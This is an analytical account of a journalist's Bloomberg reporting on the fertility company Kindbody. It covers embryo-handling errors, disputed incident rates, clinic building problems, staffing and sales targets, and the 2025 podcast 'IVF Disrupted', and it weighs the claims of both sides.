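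Kindbody acknowledged the New York incidents. It said it investigates the causes of such errors and had since introduced colour-coded dishes and extra label checks. Davalos replied on The Big Take that one of the earliest accidents was in 2021, but that she had also found a case in Atlanta from March 2023.

Bartasi responded publicly in Kindbody's *a message to our patients*. She apologised for a mislabelled embryo described in the article and said she was proud that the doctor had told the patient. She wrote that Kindbody's laboratories had an incident rate of 0.2%, "one of the lowest in the industry", and that mistakes happen in all laboratories.

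The two sides agreed that Kindbody had made serious mistakes, but disagreed mainly about whether it made more than other clinics. That is hard to settle because the United States has no government database of IVF accidents. Kindbody said its accident rate was in line with the rate in a study of a single laboratory over 12 years. Davalos objected that one laboratory is a poor comparison for a whole chain, and that Kindbody would not disclose the rate at each clinic.

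Her objection is good because an average can hide a high error rate at one clinic. Suppose that Kindbody's 33 clinics were equally busy and one made errors in 2% of cases. If the other 32 had a rate of about 0.14%, the average would still be 0.2%, but a patient at the worst clinic would face ten times the advertised risk. There is no evidence that Kindbody's errors were distributed this way, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

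Kindbody also provided a statement from Stephen Katz, who heads a company that insures IVF clinics, including Kindbody's. Katz said Kindbody's incident rates were in the lowest quarter of the clinics he covers, and that his company covers about half of the country's fertility doctors and IVF laboratories. This is the best evidence in Kindbody's favour, because an insurer can compare many clinics. But Kindbody was Katz's client, and the figures behind the ranking aren't public.

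About 63% of Kindbody's treatments led to a live birth, compared with a national average of about 43%. Davalos said the company deserved credit for this, but cautioned that patients' ages affect such comparisons. A clinic can also have a high success rate while mishandling a small number of embryos, since errors in a few cases per thousand would barely change the rate.

Much of the first article's argument was about regulation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects data on success rates, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices and some donor services, but neither enforces standards for how embryologists carry out IVF. Accreditation by the College of American Pathologists is voluntary, and clinics complete some of the checks themselves.

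In her message, Bartasi argued that the mislabelling had not changed the outcome of the treatment, and wrote, "we didn't have to be honest, but we were". If clinics can choose whether to disclose such a mistake, patients and regulators can't know how many go unreported.

Employees told Davalos that Kindbody had converted buildings into clinics too quickly. Gases from open sewer pipes entered the Austin clinic, and a leak elsewhere burst a ceiling near an embryology laboratory. Even perfume in the air can affect an embryo's development, so fumes and leaks matter more in a fertility clinic than in an ordinary office.

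Kindbody admitted that some clinics had problems when they opened, but said it had fixed the problems promptly and that they had not directly affected any patients, tissue or embryos. Bartasi denied that there had ever been a flood. She wrote that the buildings in Atlanta and Santa Monica had leaked, and that less than five gallons of water had reached the clinics. The two sides disagreed about how serious the leaks were and whether the cause was Kindbody's construction work or the buildings it rented.

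### Staffing and sales targets

Current and former employees said that an embryologist sometimes worked alone in a Kindbody laboratory, and that some embryologists burned out as the number of patients grew. British law requires a second person to witness key steps, a practice called double witnessing, but American law doesn't. Experts told Davalos that nothing fully replaces a second person. Kindbody denied that it was short of staff, saying that it assigned more people on busy days and that turnover among its embryologists was normal for the industry.

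Bartasi also described a system that tracks eggs, sperm and embryos with barcodes. Such a system can catch some errors without a second embryologist, but it can't prevent accidents such as a dropped dish.

Doctors and nurse practitioners described an aggressive sales culture. Nurse practitioners had to call people at least three times after a consultation before taking them off a list of potential customers, and managers told doctors at monthly meetings to increase the number of treatment cycles. Some doctors said they felt pressure to offer even young, healthy patients dual stimulation, in which a patient goes through egg retrieval twice in one cycle. Doctors normally use it for women who produce few eggs. It costs more and gives the body little time to recover.

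Kindbody said that it left medical decisions to doctors and denied pressuring anyone. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a doctor who is free to choose a treatment can still have a financial reason to choose the more expensive one.

Davalos's second article, in November, helps explain why the company wanted more treatments. According to documents she obtained from unnamed sources, Kindbody had cut its 2023 revenue forecast from $240 million to $186 million. It was losing an average of about $7 million a month and did not expect to make a profit until mid-2024. The company, which Bartasi had said in March was worth $1.8 billion, also wanted to raise another $50 million by the end of the year.

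On December 5, Kindbody announced an "exceptional year" with record revenue. The announcement is consistent with the documents, because a growing company can have record revenue while missing its forecast and losing money.

In the third article, on December 22, Davalos reported that executives had told fertility doctors at a September retreat to perform 12 more egg retrievals a month. The aim was to raise net income and meet the company's goals for selling shares. Several doctors called the targets "unreasonable" and warned that they could lead colleagues to push IVF on women who might not need it.

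Kindbody replied that linking monthly retrieval targets to pay and revenue forecasts was an "industry standard". Scott noted that the article did not give the number of doctors who had objected or establish whether other fertility companies used similar targets. Davalos had already acknowledged on The Big Take that quotas are common in the industry, but her sources objected to how hard Kindbody pushed the quotas. Even if other companies had the same targets, patients might still receive treatment they didn't need.

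### "IVF Disrupted: The Kindbody Story"

After the third article, Davalos told Scott that she would keep reporting on Kindbody if more people came forward. No 2024 article by her about the company has turned up, and her next known work on it is the podcast. The podcast is also her latest known dated work, released nearly five months after her story on UPS and Figure AI.

Bloomberg produced the podcast with iHeartPodcasts, the podcast arm of the American radio company iHeartMedia. Bloomberg Media said in *Bloomberg and iHeartPodcasts Launch “IVF Disrupted”* (2025), a press release from September 15, that the series would build on Davalos's earlier reporting with new details and first-hand accounts. The release named her as the host but did not credit producers or other reporters.

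The first episode probably came out on September 19, the debut date announced in the release, but no listing found confirms this. Bloomberg's *Introducing IVF Disrupted* (2025), a trailer on the Big Take feed, is dated September 18, but Bloomberg's *IVF Disrupted Ep 1* (2025) is dated September 29 on the podcast's own feed. The later date may be from a second upload, since Bloomberg has renamed that feed The Sixth Bureau and the listing now labels the episode as part of season 2.

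The series returned to the main subjects of the 2023 articles. In the first episode, "The Fertility Spa", former employees described a company that "at times cut too many corners" as it expanded, according to Davalos's (2025) summary in *IVF Disrupted*. The second episode was about an embryo mix-up. The fourth, Bloomberg's *Fertility Care, Meet Sales Targets*, examined whether financial pressure had influenced medical decisions. Patients said Kindbody had pushed them toward expensive IVF cycles and questionable extra treatments.

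Bloomberg's description of the fourth episode cites internal company documents as evidence that Kindbody required doctors to perform more lucrative procedures. Documents are stronger evidence of a company's policy than former employees' memories, but Kindbody had already defended its targets in 2023, so the main dispute was over how they affected treatment. Patients can report what a doctor recommended, but they usually can't know whether the doctor would have recommended it without a quota. A rise in retrievals or add-ons among patients with similar medical needs after Kindbody introduced the targets would be more convincing evidence.

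Bloomberg sometimes promoted the series with stronger claims than the evidence from 2023 supported. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Introducing IVF Disrupted* called Kindbody "riddled with clinical problems", which implies that errors were widespread. The first article had documented errors at four clinics but could not establish how often they occurred. The press release was more careful and included Kindbody's reply that such errors happen across the fertility industry.

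Little independent reaction to the series has turned up. The podcast Culture Study interviewed Davalos about Kindbody, and Democrats Abroad's *IVF Disrupted* reposted that podcast's enthusiastic introduction, which criticised "upsells backed by dubious science" and the lack of regulation. Some people in the industry had sided with the company in 2023. Bartasi wrote that after the first article, friends who were often competitors had offered their support at the conference.

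The articles and the podcast have no known awards, and no primary source attributes a regulatory action or a change at Kindbody to them. Davalos reported in November 2023 that Kindbody's president had stepped down and that the company was paying a search firm $750,000 to find a new chief executive. However, the president left in September, before the first article came out, and nothing links the search to her reporting.
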